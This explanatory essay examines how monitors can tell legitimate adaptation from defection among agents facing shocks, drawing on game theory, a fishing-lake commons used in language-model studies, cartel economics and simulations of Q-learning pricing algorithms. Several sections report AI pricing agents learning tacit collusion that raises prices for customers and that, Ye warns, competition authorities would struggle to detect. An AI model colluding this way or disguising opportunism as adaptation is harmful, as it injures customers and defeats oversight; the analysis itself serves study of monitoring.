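# Telling legitimate adaptation from defection when AI agents face a changing environment

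## Why a change in behaviour is not yet a breach

In a multi-agent system, several agents, which may be people, firms or computer programs, act in the same environment and affect one another's results. They often do better by keeping to a joint arrangement, such as a catch limit on a lake, even though each could gain for a while by ignoring it. An agent cooperates when it does what the arrangement requires despite the possible private gain. It defects when it takes that gain at the others' expense by departing from what the arrangement requires in the current conditions.

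Breaches are hard to identify mostly because what an arrangement requires depends on the current conditions. When demand falls or a fish stock shrinks, sensible agents change what they do. A shock is a change in the environment that the agents did not cause. Some responses to a shock are legitimate adaptation, which the arrangement permits or requires under the new conditions. Opportunism is defection that uses a real or invented shock as an excuse. An observer usually sees the behaviour but not the reason for it, and has to decide whether it was adaptation or opportunism.

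The problem is familiar from markets and treaties, and it now arises with AI systems too. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents, already used to trade financial assets among other things, that interact and adapt to one another, and they warn of feedback loops between them.

### A game that repeats, and a lake

The simplest model of the conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Say each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Situations like this, where choices that benefit the individual leave everyone worse off, are called social dilemmas. In a repeated game, the same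 players face the same situation each round, so a player can respond to a defection in a later round. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

The prospect of a reply matters more to an agent with a higher discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the agent puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Suppose one defection ends cooperation for good. Defecting then brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, while cooperating brings 3 in every round. An agent does at least as well by cooperating if its discount factor is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. If conditions change so that a lone defector gets 5, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 may have cooperated for years, but it now does better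 by defecting. So a shock that gives honest agents a reason to change their behaviour can also create a motive to defect.

The same point holds for a resource that can be depleted, such as fish in a shared lake. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses such a lake in experiments with language models. The fish are a common-pool resource, meaning that many can draw on the stock and each unit taken is lost to the others. The lake holds at most 100 tons. Each month five agents, say five boats, choose their catches, and whatever they leave doubles, up to that limit. If they take 50 tons between them, the other 50 grow back to 100, so each boat can land 10 tons a month indefinitely. The sustainable yield is the most that the boats can take without lowering next month's stock, which here is half the stock.

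Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets the capacity itself change from month to month. With $S$ for the stock, $C$ for the capacity and $H$ for the total catch, the rule is

$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(C_{t+1},\ 2\max[0,\ S_t - H_t]\right).$$

Suppose capacity falls to 60. A full lake now holds 60 tons, the boats can take 30, and an equal share is 6. If a boat has landed 10 tons every month for years, it looks odd against its own record when it drops to 6, but normal when it keeps landing 10, which is now two thirds more than its share. The stock at the start of each month is then as follows.

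| Month | All five take 6 | Four take 6, one takes 10 | All five take 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

If no boat changes its behaviour, the lake has no fish left after two harvests. Even one boat that keeps its old habit collapses the stock in three, because Piatti and colleagues count a stock below 5 tons as collapsed.

So a boat can change its catch without defecting, and it can defect and ruin the others by repeating last year's catch exactly. A monitor needs a baseline to compare with the behaviour it observes. Using past behaviour would lead it to misjudge every boat after this shock, though that is the obvious choice because the data already exist. More data from the good years would not have helped, because while the lake stood at 100 tons, "take a tenth of the stock" and "take ten tons" produced identical catches.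 No record of those catches could show which rule a boat was following.

### Change with no shock behind it

In the lake example the confusion had an outside cause, but learning agents can produce much the same confusion on their own. A learning agent tries actions, observes the rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have worked well. To do this well it has to explore, by sometimes choosing an action that does not look best in order to find out more. The standard theory assumes a stationary environment, where the probabilities and rewards attached to each action stay fixed. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that this assumption fails once several agents learn side by side. Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others are revising their policies too, so the environment is non-stationary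 for each agent even if the lake never changes.

Deploying an agent can lead others to adapt, which changes the conditions the agent faces. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous non-stationarity in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They imagine restaurant-booking programs that learn to make phantom reservations for their users. The restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, pricing programs react to the apparent demand, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. The mechanism is fairly ordinary, with each program responding to conditions that the others created.

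Cooperation can break down without anyone intending it. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) studied the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting stag together, a hunter who tries it alone does worst, and hunting hare is safe but mediocre. A hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who hunts stag, so the difficulty is trusting the partner to do so. With payoffs of 4, 0 and 3 respectively, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner joins in at least three times out of four.

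A loyal partner might join the stag hunt in nine rounds out of ten and explore by hunting hare in the tenth. The agent keeps a running estimate of the partner's reliability and moves it each round towards what it has just seen. If the latest round has a weight of 30 per cent, a single hare hunt lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.63, and the agent gives up on the stag. With a weight of 5 per cent, the estimate falls only to 0.855 and the agent keeps hunting stag. But four rounds then pass before the agent reacts to a partner who has really deserted.

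Ganguly and colleagues prove that the collapse does not reverse itself for a standard learner, because below the threshold every further learning step moves the agent towards hare. Making the agent more cautious about its payoffs worsens the problem, since stag is the riskier choice. Their remedy is to shrink the learning steps while the partner is hard to predict. This kept cooperation near 100 per cent under heavy noise in their simulations, though they also report failures when the partner's behaviour shifted very strongly.

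A monitor that has learned to predict the agents has a similar problem, called concept drift in machine learning. The relation it learned between inputs and outcomes changes over time, and its predictions fail. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines drift more broadly, as any change between two times in the joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the outcome $y$. A change in $p(y \mid X)$, the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, is real drift. A change in $p(X)$, the distribution of the inputs, is virtual drift, which can occur without real drift.

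On the lake, let $X$ be the stock and $y$ a boat's catch. If a boat always takes a tenth of the stock, its catch falls from 10 tons to 6 when the stock falls from 100 tons to 60, even though the relation between $X$ and $y$ hasn't changed. If the model leaves out the stock, the same boat appears to have suddenly changed its policy. Whether honest adaptation looks like an anomaly therefore depends a good deal on which variables were recorded. Real drift, where the relation itself changes, doesn't prove a breach either, because the boats may have agreed on a new rule.

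### Punishing the innocent and missing the guilty

A false alarm, or Type I error, occurs when a monitor flags an agent that is still cooperating. A missed defection, or Type II error, occurs when the monitor fails to flag an agent that has defected. A monitor that compares this month's catches with last year's can make both errors in the same month.

Penalties sustain cooperation by making an honest agent's expected payoff higher than a cheat's. False alarms narrow that gap by lowering the honest agent's payoff, and missed defections narrow it by raising the cheat's. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, studied this with 390 economics students in Copenhagen. Players in groups of five each had 20 points, and every point a player gave to a common pot returned 0.3 to each of the five, so giving a point left the giver 0.7 worse off. A fine of 0.8 on every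 point kept made giving better than keeping by 0.1. If the fine was misapplied a quarter of the time, its effective size fell to 0.6 and keeping became better by 0.1, whether the mistakes fined contributors or spared free riders.

The students' behaviour roughly matched the arithmetic. With the 0.8 fine and no errors, they contributed an average of 17.3 points out of 20. Across the versions of the game, errors cut contributions by 23 to 42 per cent. False alarms and missed defections reduced contributions about equally, except that false alarms reduced them somewhat more when the fine was high and the error rate was one half. False alarms also waste resources, because someone pays a fine that deters nobody. At the 0.8 fine and a one-in-four error rate, the waste averages 4 points per player per round, for the same contributions. The students would pay more to prevent false alarms than to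 prevent missed defections, and that loss of income was enough to explain the difference.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2009), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue that when people dislike risk or losses, or care about fair procedure, punishing the innocent can weaken deterrence more than letting the guilty go unpunished. Their experiments on stealing found a difference in that direction, which Markussen and colleagues describe as slight.

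A bigger reason to be careful with these results here is that errors in the Copenhagen game struck at random, at a rate fixed in advance, but errors after a shock bunch together. When capacity falls to 60, every boat that correctly cuts to 6 departs from the old baseline in the same month, and a monitor that watches for departures will flag all of them. An arrangement that survives occasional wrongful fines might not survive so many at once.

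One defence against mistaking a change for a breach is to punish slowly. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which noise sometimes changed the move they had chosen. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, the successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

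But waiting to react can reduce the boats' later catch. If one boat takes 10 tons instead of 6 and nobody reacts, the lake starts the next month at 52 tons. To refill it to 60, the boats must leave 30 tons in the water, so they can land only 22 tons between them instead of 30. The four extra tons reduce the group's next catch by eight, and the loss grows if the boat does it again.

### Five stories behind one catch

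Suppose the log for the month after the fall shows that four boats caught 6 tons each and one caught 10. The fifth boat may be responding to a shock of its own in a way the rules allow, such as by making up for a month lost to repairs. It may still be learning, and have caught 10 tons to see what that now brings. Or it may be answering a neighbour that took 12 tons the month before, since tit-for-tat calls for a high catch in return. A log that covers only one month would not show the neighbour's earlier catch.

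The skipper may also have miscalculated, by halving the old capacity instead of the new one. Piatti and colleagues traced most of their language-model agents' failures to an inability to work out how their catches would affect the group over time. The last possibility is opportunism, where the skipper knows that the figure is 6 but takes 10 and blames torn nets.

The lake loses the same number of fish whether a boat overfishes because it misread the capacity, because it is exploring, or because it is opportunistic, but the other boats should respond very differently in each case. They should give the correct figure to a boat that misread the capacity and penalise an opportunist. With an exploring boat, they may only need to wait a month.

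International lawyers have debated the same mixture of motives. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On compliance* that states that fall short of a treaty have very often not decided to cheat for advantage, and that other states properly accept some of their reasons as justification. "Very often" is a judgement rather than a count, since they also say that nobody can verify the general level of treaty compliance empirically.

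### Legitimate by what standard?

Even when a boat's motives are fully known, judging whether its catch was legitimate requires a standard. There are at least three candidates: the agreed rule applied to the new state, what a cooperative agent would have done, and what comparable agents did. These can lead to different verdicts on the same month. Suppose the boats' written agreement sets a limit of 10 tons each, capacity falls to 60 tons, and four boats cut their catch to 8 tons while the fifth stays at 10. Together they land 42 tons, and next month's stock is 36 tons. Under the agreed rule, no boat is in breach. A cooperative agent would take 6 tons, so by that standard all five are overfishing. Compared with the other boats, only the fifth took too much.

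The agreed rule lets every boat know in advance what it may do, but it is only as good as its wording. If the text had read "an equal share of half the stock", it would have given 6 tons without renegotiation. With a fixed number, the boats can comply perfectly while the lake empties. This has happened at sea. Chayes and Chayes note that the members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

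A monitor that compares agents with one another can notice that four boats cut their catch together and one did not, even without any information about the lake's capacity. But this method is reliable only if most of the group is behaving well and all of its members face the same conditions. If four boats carry on at 10 and one cuts to 6, the comparison flags the only boat that has adapted. The method also works badly for a boat whose engine is broken that month, because no other boat faces the same conditions.

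Asking what a cooperative agent would do comes closest to the meaning of "legitimate", but it is the hardest standard to apply. One way to make it concrete is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, a test moral philosophers call universalization. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version for language models in which the agents read a reminder that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. For a full lake of 60 tons, that amount is 6 tons each.

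A proportional rule is less help after a bad month. Suppose the stock is down to 20 tons while capacity remains 60. An equal share of half the stock is 2 tons, and if every boat takes that each month, the stock stays at 20. If they all stop fishing for one month, the stock doubles to 40. They can then take 2 tons each, leaving 30, and the lake will be full by the third month, when they can start taking 6 tons each every month. Each boat gives up 2 tons now and gains 4 extra tons a month from the third month on, which is worthwhile for any agent with a discount factor above one half. A boat that takes its 2 tons while the others wait therefore follows the proportional rule exactly, but benefits from their restraint. Yet a less patient agent could honestly think the pause is a bad plan.

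The standard is also harder to apply when agents need a minimum catch to survive. Each of Rehm's agents needs 7 units a month and draws on savings when it catches less. At a capacity of 60, an equal sustainable share is only 6 units, and it is far from obvious what an agent should do to cooperate once its savings have run out.

This standard requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what a cooperative agent would have done, or what would have happened, under the same shock. The estimate requires assumptions about capacity, the discount factor, need, and what the imagined agent knew. Knowledge matters because a perfectly cooperative agent that had not heard about the fall in capacity would also have landed 10 tons.

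## Cartels that could not tell weak demand from secret price cuts

A cartel is a group of rival firms that agree to keep prices high, usually by selling less than they would in open competition. This harms customers, who pay more and buy less, and antitrust law now forbids most such agreements. Cartel members have the same trouble policing one another as the boats on the lake. Each firm gains by secretly undercutting the others, and when the others' sales or prices fall, they cannot easily tell whether somebody has cheated or demand is weak. Economists worked out this logic long before learning algorithms set any prices.

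Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats detecting secret price cuts as a problem of information. A firm that has cut its price will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate, and buyers will invent offers to see how sellers react. Since nobody's word is reliable, a firm has to infer cheating from how customers switch between sellers. Some customers always switch for innocent reasons, so the firm has to decide how much switching to treat as evidence of cheating.

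Suppose ten sellers share 100 buyers of equal size, and each buyer returns to its usual seller nine times out of ten. Each seller has ten regular customers and expects to lose one each round. In Stigler's scheme, a seller suspects a rival if it loses about two and that rival gains an unusual share of those customers. A cheat that stays just below this threshold can still raise its sales by 5.4 per cent at the expense of one rival, or by about 50 per cent at the expense of all nine. If the nine pool their sales figures, the limit drops to 28.9 per cent, because their random losses partly average out. However, one of the firms supplying figures may be the cheat.

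A longer record also makes cheating easier to detect. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) describes a gambler who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20. Luck alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in twelve, so it is weak evidence of cheating, but 400 losses in 1,000 rounds would be practically impossible in a fair game. However, a longer record is only reliable if the fair rate stays the same. If buyers become less loyal and return only eight times out of ten, each seller loses two regulars a round even when nobody cheats, and that many losses used to look suspicious. More months of data would then make the seller more confident that a rival was cheating when none was.

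### A trigger price

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could survive if its members never found out who had done what. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce and cannot see what the others produce. All of them see the market price,

$$p_t = \theta_t \, P(X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the firms' total output, $P(X_t)$ is the price that this output would normally fetch, and $\theta_t$ is a demand shock that averages 1 and takes a new random value each period. Nobody sees $\theta_t$. If the agreed output normally fetches 100 and the price comes out at 80, demand may have been a fifth below normal, or some firm may have produced too much.

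The firms agree in advance on a restricted output for each firm, a trigger price, and the length of a price war. While the price stays at or above the trigger, they all keep to the restricted outputs. Once it falls below, they all switch to Cournot outputs, where each firm produces the amount most profitable for it given what the others produce. They do this for $T-1$ periods, whatever happens to the price, and then return to the restricted outputs. Every firm suffers in the war because they share one market price and cannot tell from it which firm might have cheated.

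A firm that produces $r$ in peaceful periods can expect total discounted profits of

$$V(r) = \frac{\pi_0}{1-\beta} + \frac{\pi(r)-\pi_0}{1-\beta+(\beta-\beta^{T})F(r)}$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor, $\pi(r)$ the firm's expected profit in a peaceful period, $\pi_0$ its profit in a war period, and $F(r)$ the chance that the price falls below the trigger. Producing a little more than agreed raises $\pi(r)$, which is the temptation, but it also raises $F(r)$ and so brings the next war closer. The agreement holds when these two effects cancel for every firm.

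When the added risk of a price war cancels the extra profit from overproducing, no firm cheats. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to overproduce, so it knows that a low price only means demand was weak. The firms still start a price war whenever the price falls below the trigger. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly prices, a 2.5 per cent chance each peaceful week of falling below the trigger, and price wars that last ten weeks. Such an industry would have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of its time in them.

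To sustain restraint, a cartel has to punish a fall in price even when every firm knows that none of them cheated. If low prices had no consequences, each firm would do better by producing more, and the restraint would end. *Dynamic Competition* (Ellison, 2022) illustrates this with two firms that set prices in a market where demand sometimes vanishes for a period. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If it always forgave, it would keep charging the high price however long it went without a sale, and the rival would have every reason to undercut it from the start. A price war is therefore poor evidence that any firm cheated, because firms fight it to remove the incentive to cheat in the first place.

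The more often demand vanishes by chance, the longer a price war must last to deter secret price cuts. With a discount factor of 0.95, Ellison's condition requires a war of at least two periods if demand vanishes 10 per cent of the time, and at least six if it vanishes 40 per cent of the time. Above about 47 per cent, no price war is long enough to deter them.

### What mistaken punishment costs

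Suppose honest play trips the trigger 5 per cent of the time, and a firm that cheats for one period raises this to 25 per cent. Cheating gains the firm 1 straight away. Let $L$ be what a war costs the firm, valued at the moment the war starts. Cheating makes a war 20 percentage points more likely, and the war starts one period later, so with a discount factor of 0.95 cheating does not pay if

$$0.20 \times 0.95 \times L \ge 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \ge \frac{1}{0.20 \times 0.95} \approx 5.26.$$

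An honest firm faces the same price war 5 per cent of the time. Mistaken punishment therefore costs it $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 5.26$, or about 0.25, in every peaceful period for as long as the arrangement lasts. That is a quarter of what a firm would gain by cheating.

If each firm earns 1 more per period in peace than in a price war, Green and Porter's formula implies that a war must last nine periods to deter cheating. Peace lasts 20 periods on average, so the firms spend nine of every 29 periods, or 31 per cent of the time, in a price war. A price fall that starts a war would be weak evidence of cheating even if firms cheated in one period out of ten, because 64 per cent of such falls would still occur when no firm had cheated.

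The table shows how the result depends on both error rates, with the gain from cheating fixed at 1 and the discount factor at 0.95.

| Honest play trips the trigger | Cheating trips the trigger | Smallest punishment that deters | Cost of mistaken punishment per peaceful period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5.26 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 5% | 26.3 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 10% | 21.1 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 60% | 5.26 | 2.00 |

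A more lenient trigger, as in the second row, produces far fewer false alarms, but each war then has to be five times as costly, so the honest firm saves nothing. A war that costly may also be impossible. If peace is worth 1 more per period than war, all future peace is worth at most 20, so no war can cost more than that. This limit rules out both the second row and the third, where the price barely distinguishes cheating from honest play.

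The last row could describe a lasting fall in demand after which the firms keep their old trigger. Cheating is as detectable as before, since it still adds 20 percentage points, but mistaken price wars now cost an honest firm twice what peace brings in. Green and Porter avoid this problem by assuming that the industry is stable and that each period's shock is independent of the last. They mention that firms could monitor a price corrected for the systematic part of demand. In a changing market, the cartel would need such a correction and would have to agree on it before any firm had an interest in exaggerating the slump.

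### When everyone can see demand

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, gave firms the information they lacked in Green and Porter's model. In each period, every firm sees how strong demand is before setting its price, and afterwards sees what the others charged. If any firm undercuts the agreed price, they all charge the competitive price from then on. The firms know whether a rival cheated, but they still have to make cheating unattractive, which is harder in a boom. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom captures a larger market, but the future profits it loses as punishment are the same as in a slump, because in this model they depend on average demand.

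Two firms have a discount factor of 0.6, and booms and slumps are equally likely. At the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, they earn a combined 10 in a slump and 40 in a boom. In a boom, each firm earns 20 if both keep to the agreement, but a firm that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of the 40, a gain of nearly 20. It then loses an average of 12.5 in each later period, which is worth $12.5 \times 0.6/0.4 = 18.75$ today. The gain from cheating exceeds the loss, so the agreement fails in the first boom.

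The firms can save it by lowering their price in booms until they earn only 30 between them. A firm that undercuts then gains 15 and loses future profits worth $10 \times 0.6/0.4$, also 15. The price cut can be large. If a boom brings four times as many customers of the same kind, with straight-line demand and no production costs, the price has to fall from the monopoly level of 50 to 25.

In this market the cartel agreement requires a low price in a boom. An observer who took last month's price as the baseline would see two firms halve their prices at once and conclude that the cartel had collapsed. In this model the firms never fight a price war, because they lower their prices before either is tempted to undercut the other. More patient firms wouldn't need to do this. In the example, a discount factor above about 0.62 lets them charge the monopoly price in both booms and slumps. So even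 an observer who could see demand perfectly would need to know how patient the firms were to tell which price was cooperative. Everything else that matters would have to be visible too. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) studies firms that can see one another's prices but not one another's costs.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

Economists have tested both theories on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of US railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. It was legal at the time. According to a lecture by Ellison (2022), its manager, Albert Fink, hired people to count the grain cars leaving Chicago so that each railroad knew how much the others carried. Fink also announced the official rate, but the railroads could not see whether one of them had secretly offered a shipper a discount.

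The railroads could see quantities but not each other's prices, the reverse of Green and Porter's setting. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that hidden prices and visible quantities were Stigler's original case. A secret discount attracts freight, so the warning sign on the railroads was unusually high traffic, for one line or for all of them together, and an innocent boom could look like cheating.

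In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) tried to separate changes in the railroads' conduct from changes in demand and cost. The data covered 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886, and recorded the official rate, the tonnage shipped, and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships. Ships were cheaper than trains but could not sail when the lakes froze in winter. The freeze shifted demand towards rail without directly changing how the railroads set their rates, so Porter could use it to estimate their pricing. Switches between cooperation and price war changed the rate without directly changing what shippers wanted, so Porter could use them to estimate demand. One version of the model took the dates of the price wars from press reports. Another inferred them from which of two pricing rules better fitted each week's rate and tonnage.

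Two pricing rules fitted the data far better than one. The rate averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 in price wars, so shippers did better in the wars. It fell from 35 cents just before the first war to 16 a week later, and Ellison notes that the cost of moving grain did not halve in that time.

Even with hindsight, the two ways of dating the price wars disagree. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) summarizes the data, with 125 non-cooperative weeks in the press-based record and only 82 in Porter's estimates. For 1881, the press record shows 15 cooperative weeks and Porter's estimates show 26.

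Sudden switches between high and low rates fit Green and Porter's theory, but they would also fit a cartel that kept breaking down because its members really cheated. The theory also claims that price wars follow events that look like cheating, and Ellison (1994) re-examined the data to test this. Ellison's model let unexplained demand in one week carry over into the next. It also let the chance of a price war depend on whether one was already under way and on warning signs such as a railroad's unusually large share of the traffic.

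Allowing for the carry-over resolved a puzzle in Porter's results. Porter had estimated that a 1 per cent higher rate reduced shipments by only 0.8 per cent, which would mean the cartel could have earned more by raising its rate and carrying less. Ellison's estimate was 1.8 per cent, which implied that the railroads kept their mark-up at roughly 85 per cent of the monopoly level when they were cooperating. A cooperative week was followed by another about 97 per cent of the time, and a week of price war was followed by cooperation only about 7 per cent of the time. A typical period of cooperation therefore lasted some 38 weeks, and a typical price war lasted 14 or 15.

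As the theory requires, wars were more likely to start after one railroad had taken an unusually large share, or after total traffic had been higher than the model could explain. But the statistical support was marginal, and the effects were too small to deter cheating. By Ellison's account, a railroad that cheated might gain 10 per cent of the market while raising the risk of war by only a few percentage points. If "a few" means three, the threat of war would deter cheating only if a war cost the railroad about 33 times what one week of cheating brought in.

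Either Fink was too slow to punish and the railroads took advantage of it, or he watched for something that the surviving records do not capture. Ellison also looked for weeks in which demand was suspiciously high for the official rate, as it would be if railroads were giving secret discounts, and found suggestive evidence of such weeks. This somewhat favors the first explanation, and some of the wars may have punished real cheating. The data contain only eight to eleven wars, depending on how one counts, so no statistical method is likely to identify which wars were mistakes.

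Rotemberg and Saloner interpret the same history differently. They observed that the railroads' price wars came when demand was high, which is consistent with booms making cheating tempting. But high traffic would also start wars under Green and Porter's logic, because it looks like the effect of secret discounts. Knowing whether the railroads expected the boom would help distinguish the two explanations.

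Mariuzzo and Walsh did this with grain prices. They compared what New York traders had agreed to pay for corn delivered later in the month with what corn actually cost there, and treated the gap as a surprise. These surprises set off the cartel's unstable periods, while in stable periods its mark-ups followed foreseeable changes in demand. The measure has the advantage of coming from outside the cartel, although freight rates must have influenced New York corn prices somewhat. In *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, the approaching reopening of the lakes helps to explain the railroads' rate cuts during the winter closure. The railroads seem to have adapted fairly smoothly to a thaw they all expected, and to have fought when demand surprised them.

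Unlike historians, experimenters can control what the players see. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports laboratory experiments that covered the assumptions of both theories. Players colluded more when they could monitor one another, but information about demand did not help them and sometimes reduced cooperation. The results gave both theories some support, except that the price wars looked permanent, whereas Green and Porter's firms would have returned to cooperation after a while. Permanent wars make false alarms more damaging. In the worked example with a 5 per cent error rate, uninterrupted cooperation would be worth 20 to each firm. Cooperation is worth 14.8 with nine-period wars, and 10.3 if the first false alarm ends it for good.

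## Pricing algorithms that see, or do not see, a change in demand

A simulated market lets researchers change what firms know about demand, which they cannot do for the railroads of the 1880s. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated a market based on Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of booms, with a learning algorithm running each of its two firms, and varied which firms could see demand. Fairly impatient firms kept prices above the competitive level when both or neither could see demand, but their profits fell by 43 per cent when only one could.

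The two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Customers all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each period is a boom or a slump with equal probability, whatever happened before. At a price of $p$, customers buy $10-p$ units in a boom and $6-p$ in a slump, so a monopolist would charge 5 in a boom and 3 in a slump. If both sellers charge 3, each earns 10.5 in a boom and 4.5 in a slump. A seller that cuts its price to 2.5 takes every customer and earns 18.75 in a boom or 8.75 in a slump, so the immediate gain from cheating is about twice as large in a boom. Unlike Green and Porter's firms, each seller always sees what the other did last period.

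### How the sellers learn

Each seller uses Q-learning, a form of trial and error that fills in a table. A row of the table stands for a situation and a column for a price. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and pricing as well as possible afterwards. The seller usually charges the price with the highest entry in the current row, observes its profit, and corrects the entry:

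$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $p$ the price, $\pi$ the profit just earned and $\delta$ the discount factor. The last term is the best entry in next period's row, averaged over a boom and a slump because the seller does not yet know which will come. Ye set $\alpha$ to 0.15, so each new experience moves the entry 15 per cent of the way towards the new estimate.

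Each row of the table represents a situation, defined by both sellers' last prices and the current state of demand. With 11 possible prices, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and two states of demand (boom or slump), the table has 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 rows. Without the state of demand, it would have 121 rows, and a boom and a slump that followed the same prices would share a row.

The sellers chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. After a million periods, they chose at random about 2 per cent of the time. A session ended once neither seller's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods, which took 2.3 million periods on average. Ye ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and studied how the sellers behaved after they had finished learning.

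### Patient sellers and their short memory

With a discount factor of 0.96, sellers in 49 per cent of sessions settled on one price for both booms and slumps, averaging 2.66. Each earned 6.92 per period, or 81 per cent of an equal share of the monopoly profit. In theory, sellers this patient could have charged the monopoly price in both states, which is higher in booms. Prices were higher in booms in only 28 per cent of sessions, and those sellers earned less, 5.86 each. They often failed to match each other's price, and the one with the higher price sold nothing.

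Patient sellers lose little by ignoring demand. A constant price of 4 would earn each seller 8 per period on average, compared with 8.5 from charging 3 in slumps and 5 in booms. A constant price is also easy to police, because any price below the usual one is a cut, regardless of demand.

To find out whether the algorithms punished such cuts, Ye forced one seller to undercut by 0.5 for one period, then let both follow their tables until prices returned to normal. Ye compared the resulting profits with a counterfactual baseline, the profits the sellers would have earned over the same periods without the cut. A simulation can produce this baseline with almost no extra work.

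After a cut, prices took about 7.5 periods to return to their old level. In the meantime the sellers mostly charged between 0.5 and 1.5, then jumped straight back to the old price. A seller that cut its price in a slump earned 81 per cent of the profit it would have earned without the cut, and one that cut in a boom earned 91 per cent. The cut raised the seller's profit 17 per cent of the time in slumps and 31 per cent in booms. Punishing the cut was expensive for the other seller, which kept only about half of its normal profit.

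Ye suspects that the sellers settled on one price for booms and slumps because they remembered last period's prices but not last period's demand. They couldn't tell a boom in which both had charged 3 from a slump in which both had charged 3. Ye had left past demand out of their memory partly because it does not help a seller detect a rival's price cut, but that is true only if the sellers charge the same price in booms and slumps. If they had settled on 4 in booms and 2 in slumps, both having charged 2 last period would be normal if demand had been low, but a sign of trouble if it had been high.

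When Ye added last period's demand to the information the sellers respond to, higher prices in booms became the most common pattern, at 57.3 per cent of sessions, and constant prices fell to 2.3 per cent. (The paper prints the discount factor for this run as 0.15, presumably a misprint, since the discussion concerns patient sellers.) The sellers needed more practice to learn the larger table, so Ye also let them explore for longer. The longer exploration is unlikely to explain the change, because in the original setting it made constant prices more common.

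The sellers could see current demand perfectly in both versions. The extra entry let them judge last period's prices by last period's conditions.

### Less patient sellers cut prices in booms

At a discount factor of 0.76, sellers in 49 per cent of sessions charged less in booms than in slumps, with average prices of 1.05 in booms and 2.11 in slumps. Each of these sellers earned 3.38 per period. In another 24 per cent of sessions, sellers settled on a constant price and earned only 2.37.

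Rotemberg and Saloner's theory also predicts this pattern, but in Ye's market only for discount factors below 0.583. The algorithms' discount factor was above that threshold, so according to the theory they should have been able to sustain high prices during booms, but they did not.

It is also doubtful how far the low boom price was part of a cooperative arrangement. In 99.8 per cent of these sessions, the sellers' regular pattern in booms included both charging 0.5, the lowest price above cost. Two sellers with no future to consider could charge the same price. When Ye forced one seller to undercut, the cut was profitable about 55 per cent of the time. The sellers could hardly punish a cut by charging 0.5 in a boom, because they often did so anyway and, with only one period of memory, could not distinguish a punishment from an ordinary boom. Ye thinks the pattern survives because a seller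 that departs from it while exploring soon returns to it, so the entries that support it are updated most often.

An outside observer would find this behaviour hard to classify. Prices that fall when demand rises look competitive, and they were nearly competitive in the booms, but in the slumps the same sellers earned 62 per cent of an equal share of the monopoly profit. Ye warns that competition authorities would have trouble detecting such collusion.

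### When only one seller can see demand

Ye then showed demand to one seller and hid it from the other. Both still saw all prices from the previous period. The table gives each seller's average profit per period in the most common pricing pattern.

| Who sees demand | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| Only one | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither | 7.02 | 3.63 |

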